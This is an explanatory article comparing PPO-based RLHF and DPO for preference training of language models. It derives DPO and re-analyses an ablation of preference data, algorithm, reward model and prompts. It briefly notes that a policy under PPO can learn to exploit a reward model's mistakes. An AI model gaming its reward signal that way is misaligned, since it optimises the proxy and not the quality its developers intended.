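# How much preference data, the reward model and the training algorithm each contribute to alignment gains

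## Preference data, reward models, PPO and DPO

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it to imitate example answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. Preference training starts from the SFT model. People, or another model acting as judge, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to give more answers of the better kind. The SFT model is also the baseline for measuring what preference training adds.

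*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the older method, as used for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Developers first train a separate network, the reward model, on the comparisons so that it can score answers. They then use reinforcement learning, usually with the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm, to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A year later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes less compute and is easier to run, and developers of open models widely adopted it.

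Researchers still disagree about whether DPO's simplification hurts performance. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two on five datasets with a 13-billion-parameter model and found that PPO had the higher average score on all five. Neither comparison identifies which ingredient produced its result, and working that out requires knowing what the two methods share.

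### From comparisons to a reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two answers, and a label marking which answer is better. The better answer is usually written $y_w$ and the worse $y_l$. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Other datasets take their labels from a language model or from user votes on public websites.

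Because judges disagree, the standard account of the labels is probabilistic. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each answer a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the chance of preferring one answer depend on the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward answer has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every answer's reward for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so comparisons can only be used to estimate differences between rewards.

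An explicit reward model is a network that estimates these rewards. It is usually a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by a layer that returns one number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the observed labels in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

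A pair adds 0.69 to this loss when the model gives both answers the same score. The pair adds 0.31 if the better answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if the better answer scores 1 point lower.

### The objective that PPO pursues

Once a reward model exists, the language model becomes the policy, written $\pi$: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over answers. Simply maximizing the reward would be a mistake, since the reward model is only an estimate and is reliable only near the kind of answers in its training data. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

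$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. PPO optimizes the objective by sampling answers from the policy, scoring them with the reward model, and raising or lowering their probabilities accordingly.

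### Deriving DPO from the same objective

The objective has an exact solution. Suppose one takes the reference distribution, multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this definition into the objective turns it, for any single prompt, into

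$$\beta\log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi$ appears only in the KL term, which is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Computing $\pi^*$ directly is infeasible because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so RLHF uses reinforcement learning instead.

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

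$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two answers to the same prompt it cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but that difference. What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and insert the result into the reward model's loss:

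$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\;\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO is thus reward-model training with an unusual reward model. The score it assigns to an answer, the implicit reward, is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

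and the network that holds this reward is already the policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the restriction to this form costs no generality in principle. Provided the reference gives every answer some probability, any reward function takes this form for some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the DPO paper, if training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse, the implicit rewards are $0.1 \times \ln 2 = 0.069$ and $-0.069$. The difference is 0.139, so the predicted preference is $\sigma(0.139)$, or about 53.5%, up from 50% before training. To reach a prediction of 75%, which is odds of three to one, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to grow by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Because the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, with answers of 100 tokens each it is enough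 to raise the probability of each token in the better answer, and lower it in the worse, by 5 or 6%. At $\beta = 0.5$, which the paper used for summarization, the ratio would have to grow only by a factor of 9.

The same arithmetic works in reverse for PPO, which starts from an explicit reward model. If that model scores the better answer 0.139 above the worse, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse by $e^{0.139/0.1} = 4$, the same factor as doubling the better answer's probability and halving the worse one's.

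### Where the shared optimum holds

In the ideal case, then, both methods arrive at the same policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that two-step RLHF and DPO both attain the best possible value of the KL-penalized objective under five conditions: the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data are unlimited, the optimization is exact, the reward network can represent the true reward, and the policy network can represent the optimal policy.

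Shi and colleagues then relax the conditions, and which method does better depends on which condition fails. If the policy network is too limited to represent $\pi^*$ but the reward network is adequate, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better. RLHF still looks for the best policy the network can represent under the true objective, whereas DPO looks for the policy whose implied preferences best match the labels, and these can be different policies. If instead the reward network is too limited but the policy network is adequate, DPO does at least as well as RLHF because it doesn't use a reward network. Even when both networks are adequate, the methods can perform differently if data is limited. In a task they constructed, where the reward depends on only a few of many features, RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to recover the reward.

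A different objection concerns the reference model. By the formula for $\pi^*$, the optimal policy's odds of the better answer over the worse are the reference model's odds times $e^{(r_w-r_l)/\beta}$. If the reference model makes the worse answer ten times as likely as the better one, and the reward difference is again 0.139 at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy still makes the worse answer two and a half times as likely. From cases like this, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the reference model is good, and that DPO otherwise optimizes a different objective. The warning about the reference model is sound, but it applies to PPO as well, as they acknowledge. The claim about different objectives is less convincing, because the substitution that yields DPO holds whichever answer $\pi^*$ favours,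 and with enough labels per pair the DPO loss is lowest at exactly the odds that RLHF would choose.

Yang and colleagues' argument about optimization is stronger. The DPO gradient carries a weight, $\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, which shrinks as the policy shifts from the reference toward the preferred answer. If the reference makes the preferred answer ten times less likely than the rejected one, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.44 by the time the policy makes them equally likely. But the log-probabilities of two long answers can easily differ by 50, and the weight is below 1% by the time the policy has closed a gap that large, so training can stall before then.

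### Four practical differences

Real training never meets the ideal conditions, so DPO and PPO can perform differently. The gap could come from any of four differences between them: how each method represents the reward, whether the training samples are fresh or fixed, the update rule, and the extra unlabelled prompts that PPO can use.

An explicit reward model is a separate network, so its size can be chosen independently of the policy's. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for policies of up to 175 billion parameters, partly because training larger reward models was unstable. Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against a 70-billion-parameter reward model. DPO's implicit reward is part of the policy itself, so its size can't be chosen separately, and it can represent quality only through the policy's probability of writing each text. Lin,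 Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, cite the conjecture that producing a good answer is harder than telling a good answer from a bad one, and they found the implicit reward less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar data.

PPO and DPO also train on different samples. PPO uses answers that the current policy has just written, which is called on-policy sampling. DPO uses pairs collected before training began, and in public datasets the answers often come from other models. If a DPO-trained policy develops a habit that appears in none of those answers, the loss contains no example to correct it. PPO does sample such habits, but it corrects them only if the reward model scores them properly. For datasets with answers from other models, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on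 the preferred answers, which partly reduces the mismatch by bringing the pairs closer to what it would write. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) isolates the effect of sampling by comparing ordinary DPO with online DPO, which applies the same loss to fresh answers from the policy, while keeping every hyperparameter the same.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) puts the update rules of different methods in a common form. Each training step moves the log-probability of some text by an amount called the gradient coefficient, and the methods differ in where the text comes from, what the coefficient is, and how they keep training stable. For reinforcement learning on the KL-penalized objective, the coefficient of an answer is its reward minus the penalty, $r(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. PPO also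 subtracts a baseline, estimated by a separate network called the value model, so the update depends on whether an answer did better or worse than expected. DPO always pushes the better answer up and the worse one down, both with the weight $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$, and doesn't use how good either answer is in absolute terms.

PPO's stabilizing device is clipping, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced for reinforcement learning in general. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the sample, and let $\hat A$ be the estimated advantage over the baseline. PPO maximizes the average of

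$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, for example, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a good token by more than 20% in one round. Clipping limits the step from one round to the next, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the SFT model. DPO has a counterpart to the KL penalty but not to clipping. PPO holds four networks in memory (policy, reference, reward and value models) and generates text throughout training, whereas DPO needs only the policy and reference models and generates no text. These differences don't change the ideal optimum, but they do affect where a run of finite length ends up.

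PPO can also learn from prompts that have no preference labels, because the reward model scores the answers. The InstructGPT data included 33,000 training prompts for the reward model and another 31,000 unlabelled prompts for PPO. DPO cannot directly use a prompt without a labelled pair. In the summarization experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, PPO used additional Reddit prompts that were not used for DPO. Ivison and colleagues removed this difference by restricting PPO to the prompts in the preference dataset, so that they could compare the algorithms on "exactly the same data". This means the same labelled pairs, since PPO still generates extra answers.

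The coefficient $\beta$ complicates all four differences, because the methods share an optimum only at the same $\beta$ and in practice researchers tune it separately for each method. Ivison and colleagues settled on 0.01 for DPO, a tenth of the default in the original DPO paper.

### Gain over the SFT model and gap between algorithms

"How much does each component contribute?" can mean two things. The gain is the improvement of a trained policy over the SFT model. The DPO–PPO gap is the difference between two trained policies that share a starting model and preference data. If $S$ stands for a benchmark score,

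$$\mathrm{gap} = S_{\mathrm{PPO}} - S_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \mathrm{gain}_{\mathrm{PPO}} - \mathrm{gain}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

Suppose an SFT model scores 50, and training on one preference dataset raises the score to 54 with DPO and 55 with PPO. A better dataset raises the scores to 58 and 59, which doubles DPO's gain but leaves PPO's lead at 1 point. A component such as the data can therefore account for most of the gain over SFT without explaining any of the difference between the algorithms. Ordinary DPO uses neither a reward model nor unlabelled prompts, so any benefit from a larger reward model or better prompts goes only to PPO and widens its lead by the same amount.

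Ivison and colleagues started from a single SFT model and varied one component at a time: the preference dataset, then the algorithm, then the reward model, then the policy training prompts. They measured downstream performance on 11 benchmarks. This design measures the effect of each change with the other components held fixed, but it does not divide the total gain into shares. The size of an effect depends on the range of options tested, so data will look more important than the reward model if a study compares 14 datasets, including some poor ones, but only two decent reward models. Components may also interact. The results of Shi and colleagues imply that the effect of changing the algorithm depends on how capable the reward and policy networks are. Ivison and colleagues also ranked their 14 datasets by training with DPO, so the ranking might not hold fully under PPO.

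Switching between PPO and DPO is the least informative of these variations because it changes the reward representation, the sampling and the update rule together. Finding which change produces the gap requires hybrids of the two methods. Online DPO combines DPO's loss with PPO's fresh samples. In best-of-N, another hybrid, the SFT model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one to keep. This involves no policy training, so when two reward models choose from the same N answers, any difference in the results comes from the reward models.

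## The experiment that varied each component in turn

In June 2024, Ivison and colleagues concluded that better preference data brings the largest improvement, followed by the choice of PPO over DPO, a better reward model, and the choice of unlabelled prompts for policy training. Later writers have repeated this ranking. Averaged across their benchmarks, the SFT model scores 56.8, the best DPO model 61.0, a PPO model with the same data 62.2, and a PPO model with a larger reward model 62.8. The detailed results support putting data first, but the order of the other three components is much less certain because it depends on differences of about one point.

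### The starting model and the benchmarks

Every run in the main experiment started from Tülu 2 13B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 on a large and varied set of example answers. The reward models also started from Tülu 2.

The 11 benchmarks fall into six categories. The factuality benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects. The reasoning benchmarks are GSM8k, which contains school-level maths word problems, and Big Bench Hard, which contains difficult reasoning tasks. The coding benchmarks are HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which test short programs. The truthfulness benchmark is TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The safety benchmarks are ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, and XSTest, which also tests whether models refuse harmless requests. The instruction-following benchmarks are AlpacaEval 1 and 2, in which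 a language model compares the answers with another model's, and IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a length limit.

The overall average is the mean of the six category scores, so TruthfulQA and MMLU each count for a sixth of it and AlpacaEval 2 for an eighteenth.

### Fourteen preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues compared 14 datasets by training Tülu 2 with DPO on each in turn. Human judges labelled six, two use votes on public websites, and six are synthetic, meaning language models produced them. The datasets range from 6,949 to 500,000 pairs.

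The median dataset raised the overall average by only 0.4 points over the SFT model, and three datasets made the model worse. Only Nectar (59.2) and two versions of UltraFeedback (60.3 and 61.0), all synthetic, gained more than 1.3 points. Dataset size was a poor predictor of the gain. SHP-2, with 500,000 pairs, gained 0.1 points, while HelpSteer, with 9,270, gained 1.2.

The two UltraFeedback versions differ in how they rank the answers. One uses a single overall score, and the other averages separate scores for aspects such as helpfulness. Averaging separate scores improved results by 0.7 points, as much as PPO's average advantage over DPO in the same study. A further test on subsets of UltraFeedback suggested that scoring aspects separately matters more than the quality of the models that wrote the answers.

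Training on the best dataset, UltraFeedback with the separate scores, raised truthfulness by 12.7 points, instruction following by 8.6, reasoning by 3.1 and coding by 0.8. Factuality and safety changed by 0.1 or less. TruthfulQA, the truthfulness benchmark, makes up a sixth of the overall average and accounts for half of its 4.2-point gain. Factuality stayed within a point of the SFT model's score on all 14 datasets. Ivison and colleagues infer that preference training with public data mostly improves chat ability and style and does little to teach new facts.

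Training on some datasets lowered the model's scores. Chatbot Arena collects the votes of volunteers who compare answers from two chatbots. DPO training lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with its 2023 data and to 58.1 with its 2024 data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The six human-labelled datasets average 2.7 points below the six synthetic ones, but the gap shrinks to 1.3 without the two Chatbot Arena datasets. On coding, seven of the 14 datasets left the model below its starting score.

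### PPO and DPO on the same five datasets

To compare the algorithms, Ivison and colleagues used the best dataset of each type (StackExchange for web votes, HH-RLHF for human labels and UltraFeedback for synthetic data), plus Nectar and the 2023 Chatbot Arena data. They cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback, to save compute. The table gives both algorithms' average scores after training on these reduced sets, along with DPO's scores after training on all the pairs.

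| Preference dataset | Pairs available | DPO, all pairs | DPO, at most 60,908 pairs | PPO, at most 60,908 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 500,000 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 20,465 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 180,099 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

With equal data, PPO scores higher than DPO on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. The five datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms. This suggests that a dataset ranking made with DPO also holds under PPO, at least for these five.

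Extra data can cancel PPO's small advantage over DPO. On StackExchange, HH-RLHF and Nectar, DPO with every available pair beats PPO with 60,908 pairs, by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5 points. The comparison is unfair to PPO because Ivison and colleagues ran it only on the reduced sets, and it might also have improved with more pairs. The result still matters to a team with a large dataset and little compute, because DPO needs less compute to train on all the pairs.

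The gap between PPO and DPO also varies widely by category, which the overall average does not show. The next table gives PPO's score minus DPO's for each dataset and category, calculated from the published scores.

| Preference dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
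| Chatbot Arena 2023 | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

Ivison and colleagues describe PPO as better mainly at reasoning, coding and safety. The safety advantage comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO leads DPO by 12.1 points. On the other four datasets, PPO is 0.2 points behind on average. Training on Chatbot Arena lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO, so PPO picked up less of a harmful preference from the same labels. That could be useful, but one dataset isn't enough to establish it as a general property of PPO.

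PPO's lead in reasoning depends almost as heavily on Nectar, falling from a mean of 1.3 points to 0.3 without it. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were far more likely than DPO-trained ones to work through reasoning and maths problems step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this. They suggest that this difference may explain the improvement.

Coding is the most consistent of the three, since PPO beats DPO on every dataset. Much of this lead comes from DPO making the model worse. Averaged over the five datasets, DPO lowered the coding score by 1.6 points from the SFT model's 45.1, and PPO raised it by 1.3. On Nectar, the DPO model dropped to 39.0, while the PPO model stayed close to the SFT score at 45.6.

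Across the five datasets, PPO averages 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 2.5 points lower in truthfulness, so together these differences add less than 0.1 to the overall average. Nectar is the extreme case, with PPO 6.6 points ahead in coding and 8.0 behind in truthfulness. An evaluation with two truthfulness benchmarks and no coding would have favoured DPO on most of these datasets. UltraFeedback is the only dataset on which PPO scores higher than DPO in truthfulness, and there it leads in every category except safety, where the two are level.

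There is a similar split within the instruction-following score, which averages AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval. PPO-trained models did better on both AlpacaEvals, with an average lead of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, but they led the whole category by only 0.1 points. Their IFEval score must therefore have been lower by about 3 points or more. So PPO did better where a language model judges the answers and worse where a program checks them. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, warned against trusting AlpacaEval in the *RLHF roundup* issue of his newsletter, Interconnects. He wrote that the PPO models scored well on the version that corrects for answer length but were still "extremely yappy and a little unhinged".

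### How strong the evidence for PPO's advantage is

Ivison and colleagues report that PPO's average improvement over DPO is statistically significant, with p < 0.05 in a two-tailed paired t-test. If the pairs are the five dataset averages, the published scores allow a check. The differences are 0.6, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.51, which gives

$$t = \frac{0.68}{0.51/\sqrt{5}} \approx 3.0$$

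With four degrees of freedom, this corresponds to p ≈ 0.04. Leaving out either UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena raises p to about 0.11, which is no longer significant.

The test also doesn't account for how much the score would vary between repeats of the same run. The paper's appendix gives some indication of that variation, as Ivison and colleagues list an average of 61.7 there for the set-up that scores 62.2 in the main comparison. That half-point difference is most of PPO's 0.7-point average lead across the five datasets. Using the lower figure cuts the average lead to 0.6 points and the lead on UltraFeedback from 1.2 to 0.7. PPO still leads, but differences of half a point elsewhere in the study deserve little weight.

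The choice of datasets probably favours DPO slightly. Apart from Chatbot Arena, the researchers selected the datasets for their high scores under DPO, and a high score can be partly luck. The DPO result for UltraFeedback is the same 61.0 that ranked it first among the 14 datasets, so a fresh DPO run might score a little lower and widen PPO's lead.

Ivison and colleagues also tested several values of the KL penalty coefficient and found that it was important for PPO's performance. PPO's measured lead over DPO therefore depends partly on how thoroughly they tuned each algorithm. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the project's goal was to see whether PPO could work as well as people in industry said. In private conversations he had heard that PPO beat DPO by "well more than 5% on average", although nobody specified the benchmarks. The measured lead is far smaller. The industry figure may come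 from different tests, or the companies may have had better data and better implementations of PPO, but the experiment can't show which.

### Four reward models

PPO with a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback scored 62.2. Ivison and colleagues then tried to improve the reward model by increasing its size to 70 billion parameters and by training it on a mixture of UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, Nectar, StackExchange, HH-RLHF and PRM800k, which they added for its maths. The two sizes and two training sets give four reward models.

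Each reward model went through three tests. The first was RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The score reflects how often the reward model ranks that answer higher, so guessing would score about 50. The second was best-of-N, in which all four reward models picked from the same 16 answers to each prompt on the benchmarks that call for long answers. The third was to train a policy with PPO against each reward model, using the UltraFeedback prompts, and run it on the full set of benchmarks.

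| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average (gain over SFT) | Policy: GSM8k accuracy | Policy: AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Policy: overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 (+5.8) | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 (+7.3) | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 (+10.3) | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 (+9.5) | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

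Accuracy on RewardBench did not predict which reward model would train the best policy. The 13B model trained on the mixture has the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, but its policy had the lowest average, 61.6. The 13B model trained on UltraFeedback alone scores 61.0 on RewardBench, not far above guessing, and its policy averaged 62.2. The 0.6-point difference between these averages is close to the half-point discrepancy between the two figures for the same set-up, so the safest reading is that a gain of nearly 19 points on RewardBench did not measurably improve the policy.

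Best-of-N did a little better. It correctly identified the 70B UltraFeedback model as the best of the four, but it ranked the 13B UltraFeedback model last, even though that model produced the second-best policy. In best-of-N, the reward model only chooses among answers that the SFT model would write anyway, whereas during PPO training the policy changes in response to the rewards, so it can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

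Increasing the reward model's size from 13B to 70B raised the policy average by 0.6 points with UltraFeedback and 0.2 with the mixture. Switching from UltraFeedback to the mixture lowered the average by 0.6 points at 13B and 1.0 at 70B. Although the mixture included data chosen for maths, the policies trained with it did worse on GSM8k at both sizes.

According to the paper's abstract, larger reward models improve maths performance by up to 5%. This figure is the rise in GSM8k accuracy from 53.0 to 58.0 with the UltraFeedback reward models. With the mixture, the same increase in size raised GSM8k accuracy by only 0.5 points, though it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 5.9 points. All four GSM8k scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test of 200 questions. On a test that size, the 5-point gain would be ten more correct answers, which could easily be partly chance.

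Ivison and colleagues also used a lower KL penalty coefficient in PPO for the 70B reward models (0.0325) than for the 13B ones, which lets the policy move further from the SFT model for the same reward. The 0.6-point gain therefore combines the effects of a larger reward model and a lower penalty. A more reliable reward model may allow a lower penalty, but in that case the experiment only approximately varies one component at a time.

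In *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, a talk about the project, Lambert (2024) said the team had expected larger reward models to improve performance generally, but it improved on harder tasks such as reasoning and declined on others. He added that training a good reward model isn't easy. Later studies with larger and better-trained reward models had more success.

PPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback grows from 1.2 to 1.8 points with the best reward model, because that model is larger than the policy. The experiment doesn't explain the initial 1.2-point lead, which appeared when the reward model and the policy were the same size. Lambert wrote on one of his slides, "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

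### Policy training prompts

In the algorithm comparison, PPO took its prompts from the preference dataset, so none of its 0.7-point lead came from additional prompts. Ivison and colleagues then varied the prompts separately. Prompts that more closely resembled the target benchmark improved performance in specific domains such as maths, but the choice of prompts made little or no difference to the overall average, so prompts rank last.

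Lambert had expected additional prompts to improve performance generally as well as on particular tasks. He reported better results on some subsets of coding and reasoning and called the overall picture "messy". He wrote in Interconnects that the team couldn't reliably improve performance by adding reasoning prompts.

A likely reason is that prompts carry no information about which answers are good, so PPO learns that only from the reward model. If the reward model scores plausible wrong solutions as highly as correct ones, extra maths prompts will give the policy more practice at producing plausible solutions. The value of better prompts should therefore depend on the quality of the reward model. Finding little benefit from better prompts with a mediocre reward model doesn't rule out a larger benefit with a good one. The domain-specific gains are also hard to interpret, because training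 on prompts that match the benchmark is partly practice for the test.

### Comparing data and algorithm like for like

According to the abstract, high-quality preference data improves instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, and PPO outperforms DPO by up to 2.5% in maths and 1.2% in general domains. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, compare these maximum gains directly and conclude that data quality dominates, citing "an 8% improvement from better data vs. 2.5% from PPO over DPO".

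The 8% is a gain over the SFT model, so it measures the combined effect of good data and DPO. The 2.5% is a gap between two preference-trained models. Measured against the SFT model, PPO on UltraFeedback improves instruction following by 10.2 points and truthfulness by 14.9, but not all of that gain can be credited to PPO. The 8% also refers only to the two categories that improved most. The best dataset raised the overall average by 4.2 points.

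In Ivison and colleagues' results, PPO leads DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets. This goes against another claim by Raheja and Pochhi, that Ivison and colleagues show DPO matching PPO when the preference data are good. PPO's lead is equally large on Chatbot Arena, the worst dataset, and smaller on the three in between, so these results show no simple relation between the quality of the data and the size of the gap.

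A fair comparison measures how much the score changes when one dataset replaces another, and how much when PPO replaces DPO. Lambert came close to this in Interconnects, where he described the project as a sequence of steps. DPO on HH-RLHF added 1.3 points to the SFT model's score, replacing HH-RLHF with UltraFeedback added 2.9, and replacing DPO with PPO added 1.2. In this sequence, switching to better data added a little over twice as much as changing the algorithm.

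However, the gain from each change depends on the order of the changes. With the reduced version of HH-RLHF, DPO scores 57.8. Changing the dataset first raises the score by 3.2 points to 61.0, and changing the algorithm then adds 1.2. Changing the algorithm first raises the score by only 0.1 points to 57.9, and changing the dataset then adds 4.3. Both orders end at 62.2, but the algorithm contributes twelve times as much when it is changed second.

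One way around the problem of order is to use all ten averages at once, from the five datasets and two algorithms. The paper contains no such calculation, but the published scores are enough for one. Write the score of dataset $d$ with algorithm $a$ as

$$S_{da} = \mu + \delta_d + \alpha_a + \varepsilon_{da}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all ten scores (58.06), $\delta_d$ is how far the dataset's mean lies from it, $\alpha_a$ is the same for the algorithm, and $\varepsilon_{da}$ is whatever is left. Every dataset appears once with each algorithm, so the squared deviations from the mean divide neatly into three parts:

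$$\underbrace{44.8}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{43.1}_{\text{dataset}} \;+\; \underbrace{1.2}_{\text{algorithm}} \;+\; \underbrace{0.5}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The choice of dataset accounts for about 96% of the variance and the algorithm for about 3%. The remaining 1% or so includes any interaction between the two.

These percentages depend on which datasets are compared. Without UltraFeedback, the dataset's share falls to 93% and the algorithm's rises to 5%. With only StackExchange and HH-RLHF, two datasets of similar quality, the shares are 80% and 13%. The algorithm's share also depends on which algorithms are compared and how well they are tuned. The experiment included only two, and Ivison and colleagues tuned PPO. A badly tuned PPO would have made the choice of algorithm look much more important.

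Squaring the deviations also exaggerates the contrast. Switching from one of the five datasets to another changes the score by 2.8 points on average, and switching between the two algorithms changes it by 0.7 points. Data therefore matters about four times as much as the algorithm, or about three times as much without UltraFeedback. This supports the same conclusion as the 8% and 2.5% figures, which are not directly comparable.

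The same model also splits the gain over SFT for the best PPO run with a 13B reward model. That run scores 62.2, 5.4 points above the SFT model. Of this, 1.3 points are the average gain of all ten runs, which is what a developer would expect from preference training with a typical choice of dataset and algorithm. UltraFeedback adds 3.5 points over the average dataset, and PPO adds 0.3 over the average of the two algorithms. The remaining 0.3 is the extra benefit of combining PPO with UltraFeedback. The figure for PPO is half its 0.7-point lead over DPO because the baseline is midway between them.

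The lower part of the ranking is less certain. On UltraFeedback, PPO adds 1.2 points and a 70B reward model adds 0.6. Averaged over the available comparisons, PPO adds 0.7 and the larger reward model 0.4, which is too small a difference to order the two with confidence. In maths, the abstract reports the opposite order, with gains of up to 5% from larger reward models and up to 2.5% from PPO. Prompts also help more in maths than elsewhere. Developers who care mostly about maths therefore have reason to work on the reward model and the prompts before considering which algorithm is better in general.

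### Other starting models

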